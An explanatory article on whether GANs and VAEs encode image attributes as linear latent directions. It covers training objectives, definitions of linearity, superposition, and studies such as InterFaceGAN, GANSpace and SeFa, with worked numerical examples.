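# Do GANs and VAEs encode features linearly? Latent directions, Gaussian priors, disentanglement and superposition

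## What are GANs and VAEs, and what does it mean to encode a feature linearly?

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) and variational autoencoders (VAEs) are two families of generative neural networks. They produce new data resembling their training data, most often images. VAEs appeared in December 2013 and GANs in June 2014. Both start from a latent code, a vector z of random numbers, often a hundred or more. A network called the generator in a GAN and the decoder in a VAE turns this code into an image, so a new draw of z gives a new image.

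Researchers often found that moving a code z along a straight line changed one recognisable attribute of the image, such as a smile or eyeglasses, even though nobody had assigned a meaning to any of the numbers in z. Whether attributes in general correspond to directions, meaning vectors that are the same for every sample, depends partly on how training affects the codes and partly on the definition of "linear".

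### Training a GAN

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed training two networks against each other. The generator G maps a code to a sample. The discriminator D takes a sample and outputs the probability that it came from the training data rather than from G. The two networks share one value function, which the discriminator's training raises and the generator's training lowers:

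min_G max_D V(D, G) = E_x[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E_x is an average over training images, and E_z is an average over codes drawn from the prior, a distribution the designer chooses in advance. The prior is usually a standard Gaussian, whose coordinates are independent. The first term is high when D gives real images a probability near 1, and the second is high when D gives generated images a probability near 0.

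Training alternates between the two networks. One step draws a batch of codes and a batch of real images and adjusts D's weights to raise V. The next draws new codes and adjusts G's weights to lower the second term, using the gradient that comes back through D. Creswell, White and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Networks*, compare the pair to an art forger and an art expert, and stress that the generator has no direct access to real images and learns about them only through the discriminator. Early in training, the samples are poor and D confidently classifies them as fake, so the second term is nearly flat and gives almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same fixed point but gives a stronger gradient.

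They also proved that, for a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data and p_g are the densities of real and generated images. With that discriminator, V reaches its minimum of −log 4 exactly when the two densities are equal, and D then outputs ½ everywhere. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, so real GANs only approximate this result.

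The objective V depends on the generator only through the distribution of its outputs. Two generators that produce the same distribution of faces therefore score the same, even if smiling varies along a straight line in one generator's code space and is scattered irregularly through the other's. Since V does not reward straight directions, any that appear must come from the architecture, the optimisation, the data or the shape of the prior.

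Goodfellow and colleagues showed handwritten digits changing gradually into one another along a straight line between two codes. This shows that the generator is smooth and produces convincing images between those codes. It is weaker evidence of linear encoding than it looks, because each line was specific to its two endpoints and so doesn't show that one vector has the same effect on every code.

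### Training a VAE

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) takes another approach, in which the model receives real images directly. A VAE has an encoder as well as a decoder. For an image x, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of the code. These define a small Gaussian cloud of possible codes, q(z|x), rather than a single point. Training draws a random number ε from a standard Gaussian for each coordinate, sets z = μ + σε, and passes z to the decoder, which learns to reconstruct x. Because the randomness comes from ε, the gradient can flow back through μ and σ into the encoder, so both networks train together.

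For each image, training maximises

L(x) = E_{z∼q(z|x)}[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures how probable the decoder makes the original image, given codes drawn from that image's cloud. The second subtracts a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another and is zero only when they are identical. Here it compares the image's cloud with the prior p(z), a standard Gaussian. Maximising L(x) therefore trains the model to rebuild the image as well as possible from a noisy code while keeping the cloud of codes close to the prior. Kingma and Welling showed that L(x) is a lower bound on log p(x), the log-probability that the model gives the image. Training maximises this bound because log p(x) itself cannot be computed.

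When the encoder's distribution and the prior are both Gaussian, the penalty has a closed form, ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), summed over the coordinates. A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 has zero penalty, but if it keeps those values for every image, it gives the decoder no information about the image. Shifting its mean to 2 gives a penalty of 2 nats (units of information that use the natural logarithm). Leaving the mean at 0 and narrowing σ to 0.1, so that the decoder receives a precise value, gives a penalty of about 1.8 nats. The penalty is therefore positive for any VAE whose codes carry information about images.

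### Sampled codes and learned codes

A GAN's codes are sampled at random from the prior, so they follow it before, during and after training. Training changes only how the generator maps codes to outputs. If a histogram of the codes looks Gaussian, it is because the GAN's designers chose a Gaussian prior.

A VAE's encoder learns to assign codes to real images. The distribution of these codes over the whole dataset is called the aggregate posterior. The KL term pulls it towards the prior, while reconstruction pushes the code distributions of different images apart so that the decoder can distinguish the images. The aggregate posterior therefore need not match the prior. To generate new images from a VAE, one usually ignores the encoder and draws z from the prior, as in a GAN.

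The hidden layers of the generator, decoder and encoder produce activations, the values that units take on one input. Neither model's training objective prescribes a distribution for these. The designer chooses the distribution of a GAN's input codes, whereas the network learns the distribution of its activations in training, so a finding about the codes needs an additional argument before it supports any claim about activations. Unlike a VAE, the basic GAN has no encoder, as Creswell and colleagues point out, so it has no built-in way to find the code of a given photograph.

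### Four meanings of "linear"

The linear representation hypothesis is the wider idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that used the phrase by December 2025, all but five of them from 2023 or later. They trace its popularity to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study of very small networks. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the phrase covers a family of claims about different mathematical objects. Four claims about latent codes need separating.

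- An attribute is *linearly decodable* if a weighted sum of the code's coordinates, w·z + b, gives its value or, for a yes-or-no attribute, is positive exactly when the attribute is present.
- It is *linearly steerable* if adding αv to any code changes the attribute in the output by an amount that depends on α and not on the code one started from.
- Two directions are *composable* if adding both produces the sum of their separate effects.
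- A code is *disentangled* if each factor of variation, such as position or colour in a synthetic dataset, has a coordinate to itself.

A code can be linear in the first three senses and still fail the last. For example, pictures of a white square might vary independently in horizontal position p and size s (measured relative to the average), each with a standard Gaussian distribution. A model could rotate these two factors by 45 degrees and use the code z₁ = (p − s)/√2, z₂ = (p + s)/√2. A weighted sum recovers each factor exactly: p = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and s = (z₂ − z₁)/√2. Adding the vector (0.71, 0.71) to any code moves the square one unit to the right without changing its size, and the matching vector for size, (−0.71, 0.71), can be added as well without interference. But increasing z₁ alone by one unit moves the square right by 0.71 and shrinks it by 0.71, so neither coordinate corresponds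 to a single factor. The rotated code also has the same standard Gaussian distribution as the unrotated one, so the prior does not favor either. Elhage and colleagues describe disentanglement research as an effort to impose special axes on representations that have none by default.

The direction that decodes a feature can also differ from the direction that changes only that feature. Suppose a generator with a two-number code produces faces whose age is a = z₁ + z₂ and whose eyeglasses appear when g = z₂ is positive. Under a Gaussian prior, a and g have a correlation of 0.71, similar to a photo collection where older people wear glasses more often. A linear classifier with weights w = (0, 1) detects the glasses perfectly from the code. But adding (0, 1) to the code raises both g and a, so the face also grows older. The vector that changes the glasses without changing age is (−1, 1), at 45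 degrees to the classifier's weights.

Yao and colleagues give the general reason, which is that a displacement and the weights of a linear read-out are different kinds of object. Under a change of coordinates h′ = Ah, a displacement v becomes Av, while read-out weights w become A^(−T)w, the inverse transpose of A applied to w. The two are easy to confuse because a computer stores both as lists of numbers of the same length, but converting one into the other requires an additional choice, such as a way of measuring angles. A classifier's weight vector is therefore at best a candidate for a steering direction, and the experimenter has to test it on generated images.

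The glasses example has a clean direction, but some features have none. Suppose the curvature of a mouth is c = z₁·e^(z₂), positive for a smile and negative for a frown. The sign of z₁ separates smiles from frowns perfectly. But adding 1 to z₁ changes the curvature by 0.14 when z₂ is −2 and by 7.4 when z₂ is 2, and no other fixed vector changes it by the same amount at every code. A linear classifier can therefore be perfect even when steering is this uneven. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) notes that in language models, the effects of adding a vector become less clear once the geometry of a concept is not linear.

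### More features than dimensions

All these examples have two attributes and two coordinates. Elhage and colleagues studied what happens when a network has more features to represent than dimensions. They call a representation linear if each feature i has a direction W_i and the activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. Superposition is when a linear representation has more features than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles.

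The smallest symmetrical case in a plane has three features, with directions 120 degrees apart: W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−½, √3/2) and W₃ = (−½, −√3/2). The dot product of the activation with a feature's direction gives a reading of that feature's strength. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −½ and −½. The two negative readings are interference. A ReLU, a common network component that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes them and leaves the correct answer, (1, 0, 0). If the first two features are present together, each at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, which the ReLU turns into ½, ½ and 0, so the right two features appear at half strength. If all three are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no read-out can distinguish this input from one with no features.

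The arrangement works as long as features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs and few occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress and reconstruct synthetic features. Networks trained on dense features gave orthogonal directions to the most important ones and dropped the rest, while those trained on sparse features also represented extra features, using directions that were not orthogonal. Without the ReLU, the benefit of representing extra features never outweighed the interference they caused. For three equally important and equally sparse features in a plane, the best directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle.

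Superposition is compatible with the hypothesis of linear directions, since the activation is still a sum of those directions. It rules out disentanglement, because three features in two dimensions cannot each have their own axis. It also makes directions harder to find. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that even where a concept is linearly present, a direction estimated from a finite set of contrasting examples may pick up other factors that happened to co-occur with it. Elhage and colleagues thought superposition likely in the latent spaces of generative models, and suggested in a footnote that a Gaussian latent space may force it, but they had not investigated such models.

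### Why the question matters for interpretability

Linear features would greatly help interpretability research, which tries to work out what trained networks compute and how. Beren Millidge (2023) explains why in *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, a blog post he labelled "pretty speculative". If features are directions, researchers who know the directions can measure how strongly each feature is present, amplify it, remove it or mix it with others. Millidge mentions internal lie detectors as one possible use, and regards superposition as the main obstacle that would remain.

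The post lists fifteen pieces of circumstantial evidence, and the first is interpolation in the latent spaces of VAEs and GANs. Millidge's example is a VAE trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, where directions for sunglasses or long hair gave highly recognisable images. Other items on the list are less directly about features. For instance, one can average the weights of two separately trained models, but this is a fact about weight space and could hold even if no attribute had a direction. The interpolation work is more relevant, though on its face it supports steerability only for a few attributes in the latent space of one kind of model, which is much narrower than a claim about almost everything inside networks in general.

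Readers asked Millidge what exactly was supposed to be linear. One proposed an easy check, which was to feed a trained classifier the sum of two inputs and see whether the output is the sum of the two separate outputs. The same reader called the circumstantial evidence "a big non sequitur". Another suggested that the idea made more sense for generative models, where adding the latent vectors of two objects might give an image containing both. Millidge agreed, and answered that the mapping from input to output is clearly nonlinear. His claim is about an intermediate space. A nonlinear function f encodes the input as z, and a nonlinear function g decodes z into the output. Adding or rescaling z then adds or rescales meaningful features. Testing this claim requires editing z and measuring how the attributes in the output change, so the proposed classifier check doesn't test it. Millidge's own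 estimate was about 90 per cent linear, a figure he called completely uncalibrated.

One reply gave a reason to expect linearity where superposition is present. A network that stores many overlapping features has to read each one reliably while others are active. If a feature's effect were strongly nonlinear, its size would depend on what else overlapped with it, making the feature hard to read reliably. The commenter suspected that a proof existed but did not have one. Another reply cited contrary evidence from work on erasing concepts from word representations, which had found nonlinear components that linear methods leave behind.

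Millidge acknowledged that the argument would fail if people can perceive only linear features, because everything they successfully found in networks would then be linear and the rest would go unnoticed. A commenter raised a more ordinary concern, that machine-learning researchers use linear algebra because they know it better than any other mathematics. Research on latent directions is especially vulnerable to this bias, because a researcher who picks a named attribute, labels images for it and fits a straight boundary can discover only attributes that have a name and a boundary straight enough to fit.

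Whether a network appears to encode a feature linearly can depend on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear classifiers reading its activations told black pieces from white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, which looked like evidence of a nonlinear code. When Neel Nanda instead tested whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy reached 99 per cent. In a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, Nanda notes that Chris Olah, one of its authors, had predicted in advance that some other set of features would prove linear, so the redefinition was not purely an after-the-fact fix. Still, if the second attempt had failed, someone could have proposed a third description of the board. Lee and colleagues therefore hold that a claim of linearity can be tested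 only once it specifies the model, the place in the network, the definition of the feature and the dataset.

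## Do labelled attributes correspond to directions in a GAN's latent space?

### Vector arithmetic on faces

Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced DCGAN, a GAN design that trained stably enough to produce recognisable bedrooms and faces. Its codes came from a uniform prior rather than a Gaussian one. Using a model trained on about 350,000 face crops, they borrowed a test from research on word vectors, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is closest to the one for "queen". They took the codes of smiling women, subtracted those of neutral women and added those of neutral men. From the result, the generator produced a smiling man. The same arithmetic on pixels gave a noisy overlap of misaligned faces.

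Each term in these sums was the average of three codes, because results from one face per concept were unstable. Radford and colleagues did not explain the instability, but the statistics of random codes suggest two causes. First, a code determines the hair, the lighting and everything else in the image, so the difference between one smiling woman and one neutral woman includes all their other differences too. Second, if codes have independent coordinates centred on zero, adding and subtracting three single codes triples the variance of each coordinate, which makes the result about 1.7 times as long as the codes used in training. An average of three codes has a third of the variance, so combining three averages gives a code of ordinary length. *Generate Identity-Preserving Faces by Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) also averaged several faces with open mouths and several with closed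 mouths, then added the difference to another face's code.

Radford and colleagues also built a "turn" vector from four averaged samples of faces looking left and right. Adding multiples of it to random codes turned the heads in the generated images. This is closer to linear steering than interpolation is, because the same vector worked on codes that were not used to make it. But they showed the effect only in pictures, and did not count how many codes it worked for, measure how far each head turned or check what else changed.

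A vector made from so few codes must contain a lot besides the attribute. Suppose codes have 100 Gaussian coordinates and a smile appears whenever one particular coordinate is positive. The average of three smiling codes then differs from the average of three neutral codes by about 1.6 in that coordinate and by a distance of about 8 across the other 99. With 10,000 codes of each kind, the distance across the other 99 shrinks to about 0.14. Dogan and Keles (2019), in *Semi-supervised Image Attribute Editing using Generative Adversarial Networks*, say that DCGAN's arithmetic usually causes significant changes to the rest of the face.

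### Fitting a boundary to half a million faces

A method called InterFaceGAN replaced the handful of hand-picked faces with a classifier and a very large sample. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, applied it to Progressive GAN, which generates faces of 1024 by 1024 pixels from codes of 512 Gaussian numbers. The procedure has five steps:

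1. Draw 500,000 codes from the prior and generate an image from each.
2. Score every image for smile, age, gender, eyeglasses and pose, using an image classifier trained on the human annotations of CelebA. The score for pose comes from the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth, and counts only as left or right.
3. For each attribute, rank the images by score and keep the 10,000 highest and the 10,000 lowest.
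4. Fit a linear support vector machine to the codes of 70 per cent of these images, and test it on the other 30 per cent. A linear support vector machine finds the flat boundary, or hyperplane, that leaves the widest gap between two groups.
5. Take the vector n of length 1 at right angles to the boundary, and edit any code z by replacing it with z + αn.

The support vector machine receives only the latent code, the 512 numbers from which the generator made each image. Shen and colleagues' working assumption was that the attribute's score is proportional to the code's signed distance from the boundary, f(G(z)) = λ n·z. If this held exactly, a step of α along n would change the score by λα from any starting code, so the attribute would be both linearly decodable and linearly steerable.

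For Progressive GAN, the boundaries classified the following percentages of codes correctly:

| Images tested | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 held-out images with extreme scores | 100.0 | 96.9 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 95.6 |
| 480,000 other images | 90.3 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 84.2 | 80.1 |

Overfitting cannot explain the high figures for extreme images, because the 14,000 training examples far outnumber the 512 weights and the test codes were new. But these images are the easiest to classify, since Shen and colleagues deliberately removed the ambiguous ones, such as middle-aged faces, on which the scoring classifier is least reliable. The lower row covers the "entire set", which an extended study, *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), defines as the images left after removing the 20,000 extreme ones. The extremes make up only 4 per cent of the sample,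 so including them would barely change that row's figures.

The gap between the rows is about what a loose linear relationship would produce. If a code's distance from the boundary and the attribute's score were both Gaussian with a correlation of 0.7, and half the images fell on each side, the boundary would correctly classify about 99 per cent of the top and bottom 2 per cent of images by score, but only 75 per cent of all images. Those are close to the figures for age. A correlation of 0.7 means that the direction accounts for about half of the variance in the score, so the boundary can separate the extremes almost perfectly even if half the variation in apparent age is not explained by the direction. On the same assumptions, the 90 per cent overall accuracy for pose implies a correlation of about 0.95.

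Some of the missing half may come from errors in the scoring classifier, which is how Shen and colleagues interpret weak results on ambiguous images. We can't use the accuracies to distinguish these errors from a curved boundary or from an attribute that depends on the code in a more complicated way.

The figure for eyeglasses is even harder to interpret. Shen and colleagues note that glasses are rare in Progressive GAN's output, but their accuracy table omits the share of images that have them. If the share were 15 per cent, always predicting "no glasses" would be right 85 per cent of the time, better than the boundary's 80.1. They also found that the fitted boundaries pass close to the origin, and any hyperplane through the origin puts half of all Gaussian codes on each side. A boundary fitted to equal numbers of faces with and without glasses can therefore have a good direction but a badly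 placed threshold.

The extended study repeated the analysis on StyleGAN, whose generator first maps the Gaussian code z to a learned code w that doesn't have to follow a fixed prior. Boundaries in both Z and W space separated the extreme images well. On the remaining images, the Z boundaries did poorly, while the W boundaries did much better and also outperformed Progressive GAN's. The same generator can therefore appear more or less linear depending on which space one tests.

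### What editing adds

High accuracy shows that an attribute is linearly decodable, but steering along the same weights may also change other attributes, as in the previous section's glasses example. Editing tests the generator's response directly, because the experimenter chooses how to change the code and looks at the new image.

In Shen and colleagues' edits of Progressive GAN faces, all five attributes could be changed either way. Heads turned continuously, although the labels recorded only left or right. The edits also produced many faces with glasses, and profile views more extreme than most of the training photographs. A property that doesn't describe the person in the picture can also have a usable direction. A boundary fitted to 4,000 images that the researchers had labelled by hand as defective gave a "quality" direction, along which badly generated faces gradually lost their flaws.

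The edits worked only within about 5 units of the boundary. Beyond that, the faces no longer looked like the same person. Shen and colleagues consider this harmless because fewer than one random code in a million lies that far from any given boundary. Their defence is fair if the direction only has to describe images the model normally generates, but "any code" and "any multiple" in the definition of linear steering must then be restricted to a region around the origin.

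Most of this evidence again consists of pictures, but the 2020 study also scored 2,000 images before and after editing. The target attribute's score rose in each case, and other scores often moved too. In Progressive GAN, making a face older also raised its score for being male. Adding glasses raised the age score a lot, but raising the age barely affected the score for glasses. This asymmetry is compatible with the linear model, even though the angle between two directions is the same whichever one starts from. An edit of size α along n₁ changes attribute 2 by λ₂α(n₁·n₂), and λ can differ between attributes. A score for a rare attribute may also stay near zero until the code comes close to the threshold.

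An average rise in the score shows that moving along a direction generally changes the attribute, but not that the change is equally large for every face, which linear steering requires. An automatic predictor assigns the scores, so other changes that it mistakes for age can also affect the age score.

### Holding one attribute fixed while changing another

Shen and colleagues could check the linear model by comparing the angles between directions with the correlations between attribute scores. When z is a standard Gaussian, the correlation between the distances n₁·z and n₂·z equals the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If the scores are proportional to these distances, they should have the same correlation. In Progressive GAN, the cosine for age and gender was 0.49, and the measured correlation between the scores of the generated images was 0.42. The cosine and correlation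 were 0.38 and 0.35 for age and eyeglasses, and 0.52 and 0.47 for gender and eyeglasses. All cosines involving pose or smile were between −0.10 and 0.04, not much different from those between random vectors in 512 dimensions, which are typically about ±0.04. The agreement supports the linear model because each boundary was fitted separately, which did not force the angles to match the correlations between scores. The training photographs show similar correlations, which the generator has learned.

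To change attribute 1 while holding attribute 2 fixed, Shen and colleagues subtract from n₁ the part that lies along n₂:

n₁ − (n₁·n₂) n₂

The new vector is at right angles to n₂, so moving along it doesn't change the code's distance from the second boundary. In the earlier example with a two-number code, the weights for glasses were (0, 1) and the direction for age was (0.71, 0.71). Their dot product is 0.71, and the subtraction gives (0, 1) − 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) = (−½, ½), which points the same way as the clean steering vector (−1, 1). The subtraction also shortens the vector, which weakens the edit. For age with gender held fixed, the cosine is 0.49, so the new vector is 87 per cent as long as the original. For eyeglasses with both age and gender held fixed, it is 84 per cent as long.

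In the published examples, ageing edits that had turned faces male no longer changed their gender after projection, and glasses could be added without visibly ageing the face. Projection protects only attributes that someone has labelled and fitted a direction for, and one edit that held two attributes fixed blurred the boundary between the hair and the background. Shen and colleagues suggest holding a background direction fixed as well.

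The method did not carry over to StyleGAN's W space. Almost all the attribute directions there were already close to perpendicular, so the projection removed almost nothing, and making a face older still tended to add glasses. Shen and colleagues attribute this to StyleGAN having learned an age direction that includes glasses. This is possible because the cosine between two directions equals the correlation between a code's distances to the two attribute boundaries only when the codes have the same variance in every direction. For codes with covariance matrix Σ, the covariance between those distances is n₁ᵀΣn₂, which can be large even when n₁·n₂ is zero. Since nothing fixes Σ in W space, right angles there are not evidence that two attributes vary independently.

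Another way to separate attributes is to penalise overlap between their directions when fitting them. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of Generative Adversarial Networks using Supervised Learning*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) drew 3,000 Gaussian codes, scored the resulting images for 40 attributes and fitted one linear map from codes to scores. Without a constraint, the direction for "young" had a cosine of 0.80 with "heavy make-up" and −0.77 with "male". Moving one generated man along it raised his "young" score from 0.61 to 0.99, but his "male" score fell from above 0.99 to below 0.001. Pham and colleagues then added a penalty for directions that were not at right angles. The cosine with "male" fell to 0.04 in magnitude, and moving the same man along the new "young" direction raised his "young" score to 0.90 while his "male" score stayed above 0.99.

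This is a single worked edit, and the estimates use only about six codes per weight, so they are much noisier than Shen and colleagues'. Two correlated attributes cannot both have perfect linear read-outs from a Gaussian code if their weight vectors are at right angles, so the penalty worsens the fit to the scores. Pham and colleagues accepted the worse fit in return for cleaner edits, which makes their vectors better candidates for steering than for decoding.

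### Is there only one direction for each attribute?

Dogan and Keles found some freedom in the choice of direction. They trained a variant of Progressive GAN with 128-number codes on 30,000 CelebA images, and then trained an encoder to recover the code of a given image. They could then get a direction from two real photographs, one with the attribute and one without, by subtracting one photograph's code from the other's.

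For smiling, hair colour, eyeglasses and beards, they averaged the directions computed from 50 arbitrary reference images. They then projected the codes of about 20,000 photographs without the attribute and 20,000 with it (about 13,000 for eyeglasses) onto the average direction. The projections of the two groups formed bell-shaped distributions with different means. Among the photographs labelled "smiling", people had obvious smiles in those farthest from the neutral group and barely smiled in those nearest it.

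When Dogan and Keles replaced the average with the direction from an individual reference image, the two distributions remained, and their means and widths changed only slightly. They conclude that a range of neighbouring directions can represent one attribute. Single pairs worked here, unlike in DCGAN, because the reference photographs were consistent apart from the chosen attribute, so subtraction cancelled most of the unrelated content.

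A read-out should tolerate some error in the direction. If a direction is 20 degrees away from the best one, its projections of Gaussian codes still have a correlation of 0.94 with the best projections, and the two histograms look almost the same. The same error matters more for steering. A step of 3 units along the tilted direction moves the code 2.8 units in the intended direction and 1.0 unit perpendicular to it, which may alter the image in other ways. In Dogan and Keles's edits, different reference pairs gave the same smile or beard with small differences in the background and the edge of the hair. Two research groups can therefore publish different vectors for "smile" that both classify accurately. The better one for editing will be the one whose error lies in directions that change the generator's output least.

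### Does the attribute change in proportion to the distance?

Linear steering requires equal steps to have equal effects, which can't be established just by separating two classes with a boundary or showing that an edit moves the attribute the right way. In *LARGE*, Nitzan, Gal and colleagues (2021) tested this with StyleGAN2, a revised version of StyleGAN, by comparing each generated face's yaw, the angle by which the head turns left or right, with its code's distance from an InterFaceGAN boundary for pose. A straight line accounted for 92 per cent of the variance. The boundary had needed only left-or-right labels, so the proportionality did not come from the labels.

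This made it possible to measure attributes of real photographs with the generator. Nitzan and colleagues found a photograph's latent code, computed its distance d from the boundary, and converted d to degrees or years with y = ad + b. Two labelled photographs are enough to determine a and b. For age, they took the direction from a text prompt contrasting an old face with a young one. With 20 labelled photographs, their average error was 7.46 years, about the same as the 7.59 years for a purpose-built age estimator trained on 20,000.

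To check for curvature, they also fitted polynomials of degree 2, 3 and 5 to the relationship between distance and attribute. The straight line did better with few labelled images, and even with 1,000 the polynomials had no advantage for either pose or age. The same procedure gave worse predictions on raw pixels, compressed pixels and the features of an ordinary image classifier. The result is therefore specific to the GAN's latent space, not a general consequence of fitting a boundary to images and measuring distances from it.

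A relationship without curvature can still be loose. For age, a straight line could be the best available curve through widely scattered points. The comparison is also between different faces, each at its own distance from the boundary, so it measures how well the attribute can be decoded on a continuous scale. It does not show that moving along the direction has a constant effect on each face, because some faces could age faster than others while the average stayed straight. Nitzan and colleagues found that every attribute they tested was approximately linear, but thought this was unlikely to hold universally. They add that for some attributes, it is infeasible even to find a direction that leaves other attributes unchanged.

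Karmali, Parihar and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Semantic Regularization of Latent Spaces in StyleGANs*, followed individual paths instead. Their attribute-linearity score starts from two codes, w₀ and w₁, and the points w_t = w₀ + t(w₁ − w₀) on the line between them. A classifier C scores the image at each point. If the attribute is linear, the score part of the way along should be the same mixture of the two end scores as w_t is of the two codes. The deviation at each point is

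Δ_t = [C(G(w_t)) − C(G(w₀)) − t(C(G(w₁)) − C(G(w₀)))]²

and the attribute-linearity score is the average of Δ_t over the points and attributes, so lower values mean greater linearity. Interpolation between two codes was weak evidence when the only question was whether the images looked convincing. Measured this way, it becomes a demanding test. A function that is straight along every line segment must have the form w·v + b for some fixed v, which would make the classifier's score both linearly decodable and linearly steerable.

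In StyleGAN2, the classifier's scores did not follow a straight line exactly. For a version trained on 10,000 faces, the mean squared deviations from the line were 1.18 for age, 1.38 for gender, 1.48 for smile, 1.60 for beard, 1.95 for bangs and 1.96 for hair, with an average of 1.59. The typical deviation is the square root of that average, or about 1.3 in log-odds. If the line predicted a 50 per cent probability of a smile, a deviation of that size would change it to about 78 or 22 per cent. Plots for smile and gender bent away from the line, and some interpolations jumped from a young face to an old one. Karmali and colleagues also found that scores often failed to change linearly with the size of an InterFaceGAN edit, although their examples for age stayed close to a straight line.

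These results are compatible with those in *LARGE*, because individual paths can speed up and slow down in different places while the average over many faces remains straight. The two studies also measured different quantities: one used yaw in degrees, a property of the pictured head, and the other used a logit, a classifier's confidence, which need not rise evenly as a smile widens. The attribute-linearity score doesn't correct for how far apart the two end scores are, so a generator whose faces vary less would get a better score even if its paths were no straighter. The score also applies only to attributes that vary continuously, so Karmali and colleagues exclude eyeglasses and earrings, although eyeglasses are among the standard examples of a latent direction.

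How evenly an attribute responds depends partly on how the generator was trained, so it can differ between two GANs that learned from the same photographs. Karmali and colleagues added a term to the generator's objective that makes its internal features predictive of those in a network pretrained on natural images. The mean score improved from 1.59 to 1.32. Smile improved most, from 1.48 to 0.99, while age barely improved.

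## Can the directions be found without labels?

A linear classifier returns a boundary for any labels it is given. InterFaceGAN's boundaries are accurate on new codes, which rules out overfitting but does not show that the fitted directions have any special role in the generator. Suppose that smiling, bright light and green surroundings each correspond to a direction. The sum of these directions is also a direction, and a classifier trained on the label "holiday snapshot" could fit it accurately, even though the three properties vary independently in the generated images.

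Several groups have searched for directions without labels, using only the generator's weights or its responses to random codes. The researcher doesn't have to choose an attribute, but like the classifier, these methods return directions for any model. The evidence therefore depends on whether each direction changes one recognisable attribute across many images, and whether random directions do so less often.

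### Ranking directions by how much they change

Codes from a standard Gaussian have the same variance in every direction, so their variance can't be used to single out a direction. In *GANSpace* (2020), Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues applied principal component analysis (PCA) one step further into the generator, where the variance differs between directions. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on.

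For StyleGAN, GANSpace draws a million random codes z, computes the learned code w for each, and applies PCA to the w codes. Adding a multiple of one component to any w then edits the image. BigGAN, which generates photographs in the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset, has no W space, so GANSpace applies PCA to the activations of its first layer and then finds the corresponding directions in the latent space by regression. Each random code z_j has coordinates x_j along the components. Least-squares regression finds the matrix U that minimises Σ_j ‖Ux_j − z_j‖², and the k-th column of U is the latent direction for the k-th component.

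Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, showed that one can do without the random codes. Their method, SeFa, needs only the weight matrix A of the first layer that acts on the code. This layer computes y = Az + b, where the bias b is the same for every code, so an edited code gives A(z + αn) + b = y + αAn. The layer's output changes by αAn whatever code one started from. SeFa looks for the vector n of length 1 that makes this change largest, which means maximising

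‖An‖² = nᵀAᵀAn, subject to nᵀn = 1

With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives 2AᵀAn − 2λn = 0, or AᵀAn = λn, so the solutions are the eigenvectors of AᵀA. Multiplying both sides by nᵀ shows that ‖An‖² = λ, so the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue changes the output most. Shen and Zhou keep the eigenvectors with the k largest eigenvalues.

For example, if A has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), then AᵀA has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), with eigenvalues 9 and 1. A step of length 1 along (0.71, 0.71) changes the output by 3, and a step along (0.71, −0.71) changes it by 1. SeFa would rank the first direction higher.

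The derivation guarantees that the change αAn is the same for every code, but only at the first layer. Later layers are nonlinear and can turn it into different changes in different images. SeFa also assumes that the directions with the largest effect on the first layer are the meaningful ones, which can only be confirmed by looking at the images.

GANSpace's procedure for BigGAN and SeFa's calculation are closely related. If z is a standard Gaussian and the layer is y = Az + b, the regression in GANSpace returns the eigenvectors of AᵀA, apart from differences in length and sampling error. Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli (2020), in *GAN "Steerability" without optimization*, used the same eigenvectors, obtained from a singular value decomposition of the weights. In practice, they found that GANSpace's directions for BigGAN were not orthogonal and that some had overlapping effects. Averaged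 over the first 50 directions, a step of 3 units along their directions changed the image 64 per cent more than the same step along GANSpace's, on a measure of perceptual difference, although a larger change is not necessarily more meaningful.

In StyleGAN, GANSpace ranks directions by how widely the learned codes w vary along them, while SeFa ranks them by how much a step along them changes the output of the layers that receive w.

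In every model Härkönen and colleagues examined, large changes in layout and viewpoint occurred only in the first 20 components, while later ones changed appearance and background. In StyleGAN2 trained on faces, the first component mostly changed apparent gender. The second turned the head and changed gender together, and the third combined rotation, age, gender and background. According to the supplement to *GANSpace* (2020), the first 100 of the 512 components account for 85 per cent of the variance in w and nearly all of the visible detail. The distribution along each component had a single peak, with no sign of separate clusters for faces with and without glasses. Even a yes-or-no attribute may therefore depend on where a continuous code crosses a threshold.

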